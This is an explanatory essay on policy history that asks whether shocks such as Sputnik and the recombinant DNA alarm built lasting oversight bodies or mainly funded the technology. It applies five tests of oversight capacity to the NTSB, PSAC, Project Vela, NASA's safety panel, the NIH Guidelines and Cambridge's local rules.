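# Did past technological shocks build oversight bodies, or only more funding for the technology?

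## How can oversight capacity be told apart from capability funding?

A technological shock is a sudden, widely noticed event that puts a technology on the political agenda and prompts governments to act within months. The usual example is the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Biologists caused another shock in the 1970s when they warned about recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms). A third came in 1988, when a worm (a program that copies itself between machines) spread across the early internet.

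Governments can respond to technological shocks by building oversight capacity or increasing capability funding, and they often do both at once. Oversight capacity is a body's standing ability to find out what a technology does, judge its risks and act on that judgement. Capability funding is public money for developing or spreading the technology, including research, training and infrastructure.

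Oversight capacity and capability funding are often hard to tell apart. A government can found an agency with "safety" in its name and then have it give grants to the laboratories it might have inspected. It can also fund ordinary university research whose graduates staff its inspectorate ten years later. New laws can also be misleading. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *During Disaster*, a study of how crises change policy, that many laws that follow a disaster do little more than send extra money to existing programmes, without closely examining whether those programmes work. Counting new agencies, laws or dollars can therefore overstate or understate oversight capacity. The distinction depends on what a body may do, to whom, and who controls it.

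### Three kinds of shock

A rival's success is a shock in which a competitor shows a capability and people fear falling behind. An accident is one in which the technology unintentionally causes harm or nearly does. A scientists' warning is one in which researchers announce a possible hazard before any harm has occurred.

A rival's success and an accident are worth distinguishing because they seem to call for different remedies. People who fear falling behind want to go faster and see inspection as a delay. After an accident, they are more likely to ask who was supposed to be checking. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, give this guess some support. They followed eight American issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power and pesticides, and distinguished a "wave of enthusiasm" from a "wave of criticism". When the public was enthusiastic about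 a new technology, firms and sympathetic officials built institutions that favoured the industry, and these could last for decades. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be almost free; twenty years later they thought it dangerous, and the arrangements that had protected the industry became vulnerable. Fear of a rival differs from enthusiasm, but it plausibly also leads to institutions that favour the industry. If so, the institutions created after a rival's success may be new, permanent and well staffed, and still have nothing to do with oversight.

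### The five tests

A body has oversight capacity to the extent that it passes these tests:

1. It has a mandate to find risks. This excludes research councils and promotion offices, which may stumble on a hazard but have no duty to look for one.
2. It has its own technical staff and a recurring budget. This excludes the commission of borrowed experts that writes a report and disbands, and also the office that needs the developer's engineers to explain the developer's product.
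3. It has access without the developer's consent. Voluntary testing agreements fail here, however well they are going, because the developer can withdraw at the moment the findings become unwelcome.
4. It has the power to delay or stop. Bodies that only advise, publish or recommend fail. The clearest way to pass is approval before sale, a rule that nobody may market a product until a public body has accepted evidence about it.
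5. It is independent of whoever promotes the technology. This excludes the dual mandate, in which one body must both promote a technology and police its safety.

These should not be added up into a single score. A body with the authority to stop a technology but no ability to examine it will either approve everything or stop things at random. If a body can examine everything, it may still do a lot of good without the power to stop anything, as long as somebody with power listens to it.

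Funding a technology can help meet the second test, because it trains people whom an oversight body could later hire. A country that has trained no nuclear engineers will struggle to hire a competent nuclear inspector. But trained people satisfy at most half of that one test. They also need an employer with a duty to inspect, a right of entry and some way of acting on what they find. Until such a body hires them, the money that trained them counts as capability funding.

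The tests also measure only whether oversight exists, not whether it is wise. A body could pass all five tests and still do more harm by delaying a useful technology than it prevents.

Oversight counts as lasting if the body still meets the same tests ten years after its creation, under its own name or a successor's. The ten-year threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it has some basis. DeLeo and colleagues used 25 years of data in their study partly because policy changes often take a decade or more to appear. As of December 2026, no body founded after 2016 can yet qualify as lasting.

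### A worked example: the National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) easily passes the first test, since its whole job is to establish the probable cause of transportation accidents and recommend ways to prevent future ones.

The NTSB also has its own staff and budget. FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives* records that it opened in 1967 with 185 staff from an existing aviation safety bureau. OpenTheBooks' *National Transportation Safety Board* shows its yearly spending rising from $4 million in 1968 to $127 million in 2023, unadjusted for inflation. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the board to send Congress a copy of any budget request when it sends the request to the President, and bars other agencies from requiring prior approval. An administration could still propose deep cuts to the board's budget, but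 Congress would know how much the board had requested.

The NTSB has strong powers of access. Under the U.S. Code, its investigators may enter an accident site, inspect records and test wreckage. Since 2024 they may also require manufacturers to hand over the design data the board needs to simulate a crash itself. If a company ignores a subpoena, the board can go to a federal court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt. But most of these powers begin only after an accident, and the board can demand much less information about an aircraft that has not crashed. It would therefore be a poor model for any technology whose first accident would be intolerable.

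Congress first placed the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) inside the new Department of Transportation, which both ran and regulated parts of the system whose failures the board was investigating. In 1974 Congress voted to separate the board from the department, effective April 1975. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the reasoning that no agency could do such work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from any other. According to the NTSB, the President nominates the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and they serve five-year terms.

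The fourth test is the one it fails. The NTSB cannot ground an aircraft or close a railway. It sends recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation may refuse them. But under the U.S. Code the Secretary must answer within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, and the board must put both the recommendation and the answer in a public database. (There is a small exception to the rule that it only recommends: the board also hears appeals in disputes over certificates, such as those that pilots hold.)

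The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed, a high figure for a body with no power to compel. But this is the board's own count, it leaves out close to 3,000 recommendations that were still open, and some recipients would presumably have made the changes anyway. The fairest reading is that the United States has split oversight of transport between the NTSB, which investigates, and a department that can give orders, and that the NTSB has real influence over the department. On its own, the NTSB has four-fifths of what the tests require, and has had it for far longer than ten years.

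### How shocks change policy

Governments can't attend to every problem, so only some reach the agenda (Signé 2026, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*). The most widely used account of how a problem gets there comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count over 30,000 citations of his 1984 book. Kingdon described three streams that mostly run separately: problems competing for notice; solutions, which officials and experts develop whether or not anybody asks for them; and politics, which includes who holds office, what interest groups want and the national mood. Occasionally a window opens in which somebody can join the three and get a decision. A shock helps to open it by pushing one problem to the front.

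Most policy windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), and attention tends to shift before officials can design a solution from scratch. A solution may therefore have to exist before the shock does. This suggests that capability funding has a built-in advantage, although Kingdon's theory was not designed to settle that question. A proposal to give an existing programme more money is almost always ready, because the programme already has staff, a budget line and supporters in the legislature. A new inspectorate needs legal powers and a definition of what it inspects, and someone must have worked those out in advance.

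DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report the criticism that scholars who apply Kingdon's framework often fail to define its terms consistently. A theory with loosely defined terms can fit almost any story after the fact, so the framework is safer to use as a list of things to look for, such as whether there was a draft and who was pushing it, than as a prediction.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, sought a narrower definition of "focusing event". Kingdon had used the term for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience, which Birkland (2018) considers too broad. Birkland's definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, covers events that are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or reveal the possibility of it, concentrate the harm on a particular place or community, and become known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. Birkland calls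 these *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand whether one will focus attention. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States repeatedly capture attention but seldom change the law.

An accident fits this definition well. A scientists' warning fits only partly, since the possible harm may have no particular location, and a rival's success hardly fits at all. The wider term "shock" covers all three, but findings about disasters may not apply to a satellite launch. The term still excludes problems that develop slowly. When DeLeo and colleagues tested COVID-19 against Birkland's definition, they found that it had dominated both Congress and the press but did not qualify, partly because it unfolded over a long period and experts had anticipated it.

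Kingdon and Birkland explain how problems gain attention, and a 1972 article by Anthony Downs on environmental politics describes how that attention fades. In Downs's cycle, few people notice a problem at first. Its discovery then brings alarm and great enthusiasm for solving it. Interest declines after people realise what a solution would cost, and from then on the problem gets only occasional notice. On a pessimistic reading, this means that oversight created in response to public alarm will not last once the public loses interest.

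Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea of such a cycle against the record of the American government. They coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which a federal organisation began, ended or was replaced by another. They found the cycle, with a clear peak decade in nearly every policy area. In environmental policy, 67 percent of the events fell after 1969. But the organisations mostly did not vanish when interest waned, because the government replaced them with successors far more often than it abolished them. In commerce policy, successions made up 38 percent of events in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood also noted that Downs left unclear whether the public recognises the costs before or after the government sets up an organisation. If it is after, public alarm has already produced an agency with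 staff and clients, and agencies do not disappear merely because voters lose interest.

This is why a successor's name counts towards "lasting" but is not enough on its own. Peters and Hogwood concede that a reorganisation can leave the work of government unchanged, and that an agency can change its policy completely while keeping the same structure. An inspectorate could lose its right of entry in its third year, for example, and still be on the organisation chart in its fiftieth.

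### Two traps

People remember famous shocks because something followed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 technologies cause alarm and 10 of the alarms leave a lasting oversight body. If historians write up nine of those 10 but only five of the other 90, a reader who studies every written case will find that alarm produced oversight in nine of 14, or 64 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent. This error comes from selecting cases by their outcome. Its direction is realistic, since according to Birkland many disasters never produce the mobilisation that changes an agenda.

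The definition of a shock requires that governments acted within months, so it excludes the alarms they ignored. A collection of shocks therefore cannot show how often alarm leads to action, but it can show what kind of action followed if it includes shocks that led only to funding as well as those that led to inspectors.

A body founded after a shock might have been created anyway. The NTSB, for example, took over existing investigators from the Civil Aeronautics Board as part of a general reorganisation of transport agencies, so its opening date alone isn't evidence that a crash prompted it. Congress had made the Commerce Department responsible for investigating aircraft accidents in 1926, and the work had passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a chapter on why policies stay the same for decades and then change abruptly, Cairney (2011) cautions against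 equating an abrupt change with a single event.

Whether a plan for the body existed before the shock reveals little about the shock's effect. If Kingdon is right, successful reforms will usually have an earlier draft, because without one they would not have been ready during the short period when they could pass. A draft that was already moving through the legislature suggests that the shock affected only the timing, while one that had been stuck for years, as oil-spill legislation was before the Exxon Valdez, suggests that the shock helped it pass.

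## What did Sputnik lead the United States to build?

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a 184-pound metal sphere carrying a radio transmitter. Both superpowers had promised to orbit a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, but the American public had assumed that the United States would go first. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), a study of President Dwight Eisenhower's decisions, the satellite frightened people less than the rocket that launched it. A rocket that could reach orbit could presumably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

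Sputnik is the standard example of a shock caused by a rival's success, and commentators still call such events "Sputnik moments", including in AI. The American response was mostly spending. Within a year the United States had a space agency, a military research agency and a federal programme for science education, none of which had the job of restraining anyone. But Eisenhower also gained a committee that gave him technical advice independent of the armed services, and the military research agency later developed ways of detecting nuclear tests.

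### From the launch to the new agencies

The public was probably less alarmed than is often assumed. *Eisenhower for Our Time* discusses the historian Yanek Mieczkowski's argument that most Americans did not panic and that politicians and journalists generated the crisis. A survey from the time gives him some support, finding that 95 percent of Americans had heard of Sputnik but 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought. Some politicians also had elections in mind. George Reedy, an adviser to the Democratic Senate leader Lyndon Johnson, recalled in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998) that a fellow Democrat had recommended space to him as an issue partly because it could "clobber the Republicans". Alarm in Congress and the press was evidently enough to make the government act.

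Scientific advice to the president changed first. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) reports that President Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee in 1951 but never asked it for advice. Eisenhower met the committee eleven days after Sputnik's launch. Its chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, urged him to appoint a science adviser. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added that the adviser would need a committee behind him, and that the country needed leadership more than money. On 7 November Eisenhower named Killian as his adviser. The old committee moved into the White House and became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a change that NASA's *65 Years Ago* dates to 21 November.

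After Sputnik, the United States created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958. Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy put all military space work under it because many people blamed rivalry among the army, navy and air force for the country's slow progress on missiles.

The civilian space agency took longer because politicians disagreed about who should run it. Some members of Congress wanted to give space to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Others wanted a new Department of Science and Technology. Eisenhower at first preferred to leave space with the Defense Department, but the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) persuaded him to support a civilian agency based on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, an aviation research body founded in 1915. He signed the Space Act on 29 July 1958,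 and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October. According to NASA's account of its origins, 8,000 of its first 8,240 staff came from the aviation committee.

Reedy counted the Space Act among the three or four major laws of the century that began with Congress instead of the president. He worked for Johnson, so he had some reason to credit Congress, but Eisenhower's reluctance makes the claim believable.

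The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1958, also had origins before Sputnik. Eisenhower had wanted to help states build classrooms, but the fight over racial segregation in schools made such a bill very hard to pass. Marion Folsom, his secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that the administration had decided to switch to supporting mathematics and science teaching before the satellite went up.

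This history fits Kingdon's theory fairly well, in which policy proposals exist before the problem that gets them adopted. The advisory committee, the aviation laboratories and the education plan all existed before October 1957, and Sputnik produced the votes for them. No comparable plan seems to have existed for a body to inspect rockets or satellites. It is also hard to see who would have asked for one, since the government was paying for nearly all rockets and satellites and was being criticized for having too few. The lack of a space inspectorate is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that fear of a rival prevents oversight.

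### The money

NASA's first budget, for fiscal 1959 (July 1958 to June 1959), gave it $331 million in budget authority, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. The Defense Department had $490 million for space that year. By fiscal 1965, NASA's budget authority had grown to nearly sixteen times its 1959 level.

The table shows those figures beside outlays from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, which begin in 1962. Budget authority is what Congress allows an agency to commit. Outlays are what the agency pays, often later, so they peaked a year after budget authority did. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

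| Fiscal year | NASA budget authority ($ million) | NASA outlays ($ million) | Share of all federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 331 | – | – |
| 1961 | 964 | – | – |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 1,257 | 1.2% |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 4,171 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 5,092 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 5,933 | 4.4% |
| 1970 | 3,746 | 3,752 | 1.9% |
| 1975 | 3,229 | 3,269 | 1.0% |

Sputnik accounts for only part of this rise. About 87 percent of the growth in budget authority between fiscal 1959 and fiscal 1965 came after fiscal 1961. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first human in orbit, and the following month President Kennedy proposed sending astronauts to the Moon. Sputnik led to NASA's creation, but this second Soviet success did much more to increase its funding. NASA's share of federal spending then fell almost as fast as it had risen, and was 1 percent or less from 1975 into the late 1980s,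 according to Government Printing Office figures.

Eisenhower asked Congress for $1.6 billion for education over four years, or $400 million a year, which was more than NASA's first budget. The House removed his proposed 10,000 scholarships a year and put the $120 million they would have cost into a student loan fund. The *National Defense Education Act of 1958* also authorised 1,000 fellowships in its first fiscal year and 1,500 in each of the next three. It created no inspection duties and prohibited federal control of education.

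### Eisenhower's resistance to a crash programme

Eisenhower thought most of the demands for money were an overreaction. At his first press conference after the launch, he called Sputnik "one small ball in the air". According to NASA's history of the episode, many people concluded that he was out of touch.

He had better information than his critics. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956, and their pictures showed that the Soviet Union was still testing its long-range missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them. He could not reveal this publicly without exposing the flights.

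The pressure grew in November 1957, when the Gaither Committee reported. Eisenhower had asked it to study a proposal for fallout shelters, but it also recommended raising defence spending by $3–5 billion a year for five years, not counting the shelters, and increasing the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. Eisenhower objected that spending on this scale would damage the economy on which American security rested. He also wanted to wait because the first missiles ran on liquid fuel, which crews had to load just before launch, and solid-fuelled missiles would soon make them obsolete. The defence budget eventually rose by about $2 billion. Eisenhower was no keener on a race to the Moon, and told Republican leaders that he didn't think "we have an enemy on the moon".

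Historians have mostly sided with Eisenhower. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge*, concluded that Eisenhower's refusal to take extreme measures "proved fully justified", but that he failed to convince Americans that all was well. His refusal looks justified on missiles. Rigden points out that even the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote in his memoirs that his country had lagged well behind in both warheads and missiles at the time. Divine's criticism seems a little harsh, since Eisenhower could not publish the photographs that would have proved his case, and it is weaker if Mieczkowski is right that most Americans never panicked.

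Eisenhower's restraint matters here because Sputnik could easily have led to a much larger spending programme. He kept spending down because, as a former general, he was willing to doubt his own military, and secret evidence allowed him to do so. On technical questions, he needed someone else to raise the doubts.

### The President's Science Advisory Committee

When Sputnik was launched, the committee that became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was the White House's only source of independent scientific advice, according to a document in the Ford Library. PSAC had eighteen scientists and engineers who met for two days a month, several hundred more on specialist panels, and about a dozen full-time scientists on the science adviser's staff. *Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists who advise the American government, describes PSAC's main function as providing independent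 advice that could offset the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" of government agencies.

The debate over a nuclear test ban shows how this worked. In 1955 Eisenhower discussed a ban with Lewis Strauss of the AEC and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who all opposed it. In early 1958 Killian asked the physicist Hans Bethe to chair a panel on whether the United States could detect Soviet tests in the atmosphere, how the two countries' weapons compared, and how a ban would affect the American weapons laboratories. PSAC reviewed the panel's report and, with one member dissenting, recommended ending tests in principle and holding talks with the Soviet Union about monitoring. Killian, Rabi and Bethe told Eisenhower that American weapons were better and that a ban would preserve that lead.

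PSAC did best on the first of the five tests. Its duty to look for faults in other people's programmes was close to a mandate to find risks. It also had a small technical staff of its own, but it could not delay or stop anything, and its access depended on having a president who wanted its opinion. Guyford Stever, who later took over some of PSAC's work, credits the White House science office with "killing some truly bad ideas" in military technology (*In War and Peace*, 2002). Like the NTSB, PSAC got results by persuading people who could give orders, but it lacked the NTSB's legal right to an answer.

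PSAC was independent of the armed services but less clearly independent of science. Its members came largely from universities and laboratories that wanted federal research money. It published reports on high-energy accelerators and in favour of stronger American science, and it proposed NASA. PSAC did not have a full dual mandate, but it both criticised government technology and lobbied for some of it.

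President Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in early 1973. The usual explanation is that PSAC had embarrassed him. Its members questioned whether his antimissile system would work, former members and advisers criticised the system before Congress, and PSAC's chairman publicly denounced the supersonic airliner that the White House supported. Stever considers this explanation too simple. Under Kennedy, the National Security Council's staff had grown much larger and taken over the defence questions on which PSAC had built its reputation. PSAC was left with subjects such as food and the environment, where physicists had less authority and the answers were less clear. Both explanations can be true, since a committee with less support in the White House was easier to punish.

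PSAC was easy to abolish. Its members learned at a meeting in the autumn of 1972 that it would be their last. Nixon announced the plan to abolish the wider science office the following January, and Congress had 60 days to respond but did nothing. Many of the office's functions went to the National Science Foundation, which mainly funded scientists. A new White House science office opened in 1976, but Rigden judges that presidents have largely isolated their science advisers since then. PSAC lasted fifteen years, past the ten-year threshold, but it met so few of the five tests that it had little oversight capacity to preserve.

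### Project Vela

ARPA existed to develop military technology. One of its early programmes, Project Vela, looked for ways to detect nuclear explosions in space, at ground level and underground. Later, as DARPA, the agency also funded the first emergency response team for the internet.

Detection mattered because the United States would accept a test ban treaty only if an effective control system policed it, according to *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper on the underground part of the programme. In May 1960 Eisenhower announced a large expansion of this underground work, and spending rose from $10 million in one fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next. That was equal to roughly 7 percent of NASA's budget authority for fiscal 1961, a considerable sum for a programme meant to detect cheating.

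For the satellites, ARPA relied on organisations that built weapons. Sandia Lab News (2023) describes how the Air Force oversaw the satellites' design, manufacture and launch while the AEC supplied the instruments. The first pair carried sensors to detect the optical and electromagnetic signals of an explosion. DARPA's *Vela* links the satellites to the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. ARPA later oversaw the development of a worldwide network of seismographs, which record ground movement, to detect underground tests.

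The satellites built to detect nuclear explosions are the strongest evidence from the Sputnik years that capability funding can build the means of verification. They depended on rockets and on people who knew what a nuclear explosion looked like, and the United States had both because it had funded missiles and bombs. Unlike many inspectorates, the satellites did not need the developer's consent. The Soviet Union could refuse to admit inspectors, but it could not easily stop a satellite from observing. Sputnik may have helped by accident, because it crossed many borders without a diplomatic protest. Within days, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally established the freedom of space.

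Sputnik deserves only some of the credit for Vela. Eisenhower had raised a test ban two years before the launch, and public pressure for one came from radioactive fallout, not satellites. Without that pressure, ARPA might have used the same rockets and physicists for something else. The 1963 treaty also left underground tests legal, although Vela had spent heavily on detecting them. ARPA supplied instruments but had no authority over the people whose explosions it could detect, and Vela gave no American body new powers over American rockets or bombs.

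Sputnik was therefore mostly, but not purely, a spending shock. PSAC improved some important decisions for as long as presidents listened, and Vela solved part of a verification problem. Neither could refuse permission for anything, and both received little money compared with what the United States spent on missiles and space.

### Safety at NASA

From the start, NASA both developed spacecraft and judged whether they were safe to fly. In January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts, according to Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns*. Later that year, Congress created an outside safety panel for NASA, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which was not a response to Sputnik.

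The panel was a cautious reform. Under the law, it reviewed the safety studies NASA referred to it, advised NASA's administrator on hazards, and did whatever else the administrator requested. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* (1967), the internal instruction that put the law into effect, let the administrator appoint all nine members, up to four of them NASA employees. The panel's staff were full-time NASA employees. Under the instruction, the panel was to receive all the information it needed and could visit NASA's and contractors' sites, but it had to arrange those visits through the administrator.

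In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven, because a joint in a booster rocket failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called its chapter on safety "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At two NASA centres the safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

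The rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints had one problem in the shuttle's first nine flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half of the missions had one. NASA had the data, but nobody had compiled it to look for a trend. The outside panel had been reviewing the shuttle since 1971, but the commissioners found no sign that it had ever examined the joint in detail.

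The commissioners also found evidence that capability funding can pay for oversight. During the Moon programme and for a while afterwards, NASA used some of its rocket funding to run an extensive safety programme, with deliberate duplication so that one group could catch what another missed. But after NASA declared the shuttle operational, its managers decided that routine flights needed less checking, and they let the safety workforce at one centre shrink while the number of flights rose. A developer that employs its own safety staff can cut them when it loses interest in their work.

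After the accident, NASA set up a new safety office whose head reported directly to the administrator. The outside panel changed only after the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003. The investigators criticised the panel as ineffective, and all its members and consultants resigned. Their chair wrote in a letter, reported by SpaceNews, that they were resigning so that NASA and Congress would be free to reshape the panel. Flight International reported that none of the nine replacements was a current or former NASA employee. Congress also required the panel to report annually to Congress as well as to the administrator, and NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* lists the agency's management and culture among the subjects the panel now advises on.

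The panel has lasted, and it is more independent than when Congress created it. NASA scheduled a panel meeting for 31 August 2026, more than 59 years after the Apollo 1 fire. But the administrator still renews the panel's charter, and the panel still cannot stop a launch.

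## What did the recombinant DNA alarm build?

In the early 1970s, biologists found easy ways to join DNA from different organisms into recombinant DNA. Some of them warned that what they created might cause disease, although nobody had fallen ill.

The alarm led to oversight, whereas Sputnik had led mostly to spending. Within two years of a public call for a moratorium in July 1974, the United States had a federal advisory committee, a set of safety rules and a requirement for local committees to apply them. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the system, was also a major funder of the research. Its main sanction was to withhold grants, so a company that did not need a grant could ignore the rules.

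### What biologists feared

Biologists use restriction enzymes to cut DNA at particular points. In 1972 researchers in California discovered that one of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it can join together. A researcher could now open a plasmid (a ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another), insert a gene from another species, and return the plasmid to a bacterium. The bacterium would copy the foreign gene whenever it multiplied.

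Biologists usually used the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to give it genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, a teacher there, telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might infect people and perhaps give them cancer. Berg postponed that part of the experiment. Other biologists worried about making harmless bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins.

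Laboratory habits were worrying. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes biologists sucking cultures into pipettes with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths. Many had little training in handling germs. Some evidence was reassuring, however. About 100 scientists reviewed the risks of tumour viruses in January 1973. By then, several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with one such virus, SV40, and the available information showed no change in their cancer rates.

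### From a warning to a federal committee

In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a Gordon Conference, an informal scientific meeting, about joining DNA from different plasmids. Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the remaining participants voted to send and publish a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem.

The academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974. That July they asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. They also asked NIH to set up a committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. They did not ask for more research money. Many scientists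 at the January 1973 meeting had feared that buying safety equipment would leave less of their grants for research.

NIH created the committee, which became known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), in October 1974, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). Kingdon's theory suggests that this took only three months because Berg's group had proposed a solution in the same document as the problem, and NIH could adopt it without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

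The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 people attended, nearly all molecular biologists, along with 16 journalists. NIH paid for most of it. The scientists mainly discussed how to resume the work safely. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria or viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained legal liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up controlling the research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

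On the last morning the organisers presented a statement they had written overnight. Only four or five people voted against it. The RAC met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### How the NIH Guidelines worked

NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the full Guidelines in June 1976. They followed two principles from Asilomar, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises: scientists should plan containment as part of the experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk.

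Physical containment ranged from P1, the least restrictive laboratory level, to P4, the most restrictive. Biological containment depended on the choice of bacteria, viruses and plasmids, some of which NIH had to certify before anyone could use them. The Guidelines also required each funded institution to set up a biosafety committee to oversee its own experiments. NIH policy now requires each committee to have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the local community, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

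The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the Guidelines at first bound only research that NIH supported. A committee of federal agencies later agreed to apply them to other federally funded work. NIH could enforce them because few academic biologists could manage without grants. In 1980 an American investigator carried out the first gene transfer experiments on humans, in Italy and Israel. The investigator was later censured for misleading regulators and lost access to NIH funding.

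The RAC clearly passes the first of the five tests, since its job was to evaluate hazards. It also had plenty of expertise, although its members were mostly working researchers, not full-time inspectors. Through NIH it had considerable power to stop a grant-holder's experiment. It did worst on independence, because NIH was a major funder of the research it oversaw. At a public hearing in 1976, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss raised the related problem that the scientists helping to write the rules were also doing the experiments.

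Access was weak too, because NIH relied on institutions to watch their own staff. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified while trying to clone the rat insulin gene in early 1977. His colleagues learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The breach was exposed because rumours led the university to investigate, and nothing in Yi's account suggests that NIH would have found it on its own.

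### The companies

Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The application named Boyer and the geneticist Stanley Cohen as inventors, and both had signed the July call for restraint. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions. Most people at Asilomar probably did not know about it. Stanford later argued that the patent would help safety, because the university could require companies to follow the Guidelines as a condition of a licence. Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the commercial races that followed.

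In April 1976 Boyer and a venture capitalist, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech to make drugs, mainly human insulin, with recombinant DNA. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, so Boyer hired chemists to build an artificial gene instead. The Guidelines did not restrict this approach in the same way, because the worry behind them was about unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, and an artificial gene had none. Genentech's bacteria produced insulin in 1978. A rival, Walter Gilbert of Harvard, took his insulin experiments to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British biological warfare research site.

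Genentech avoided the rules by removing the hazard they addressed, which is a fairly good outcome for a regulator. But a company without federal grants had no legal duty to follow the Guidelines, so the outcome would have been less reassuring if the easiest way around them had also been the most dangerous. This legal gap grew with the industry. Commercial uses soon made up at least 95 percent of all uses of recombinant DNA (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*).

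### The city of Cambridge

Local government closed part of the gap. In 1976, several Harvard biologists objected to the university's plan for a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who often clashed with Harvard, learned of the dispute from a newspaper story. At public hearings, he asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the country's most densely populated cities.

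The city council halted recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board reported in January 1977. The council took its advice and banned P4 research, made the NIH Guidelines compulsory and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' committees. The rules were stricter than NIH's. They rested on the city's legal powers over public health, and the city had no research programme to protect.

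This oversight nearly disappeared within three years. The council accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, and by the spring of 1979 the city committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. The rules came back because Biogen, a company Gilbert had helped to found, wanted them. It was looking for a laboratory site in 1980 and preferred a city that had already debated recombinant DNA to a neighbour that might start debating it later. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused to reapply for its permit every year. The council passed revised rules in April 1981, with only Vellucci voting against.

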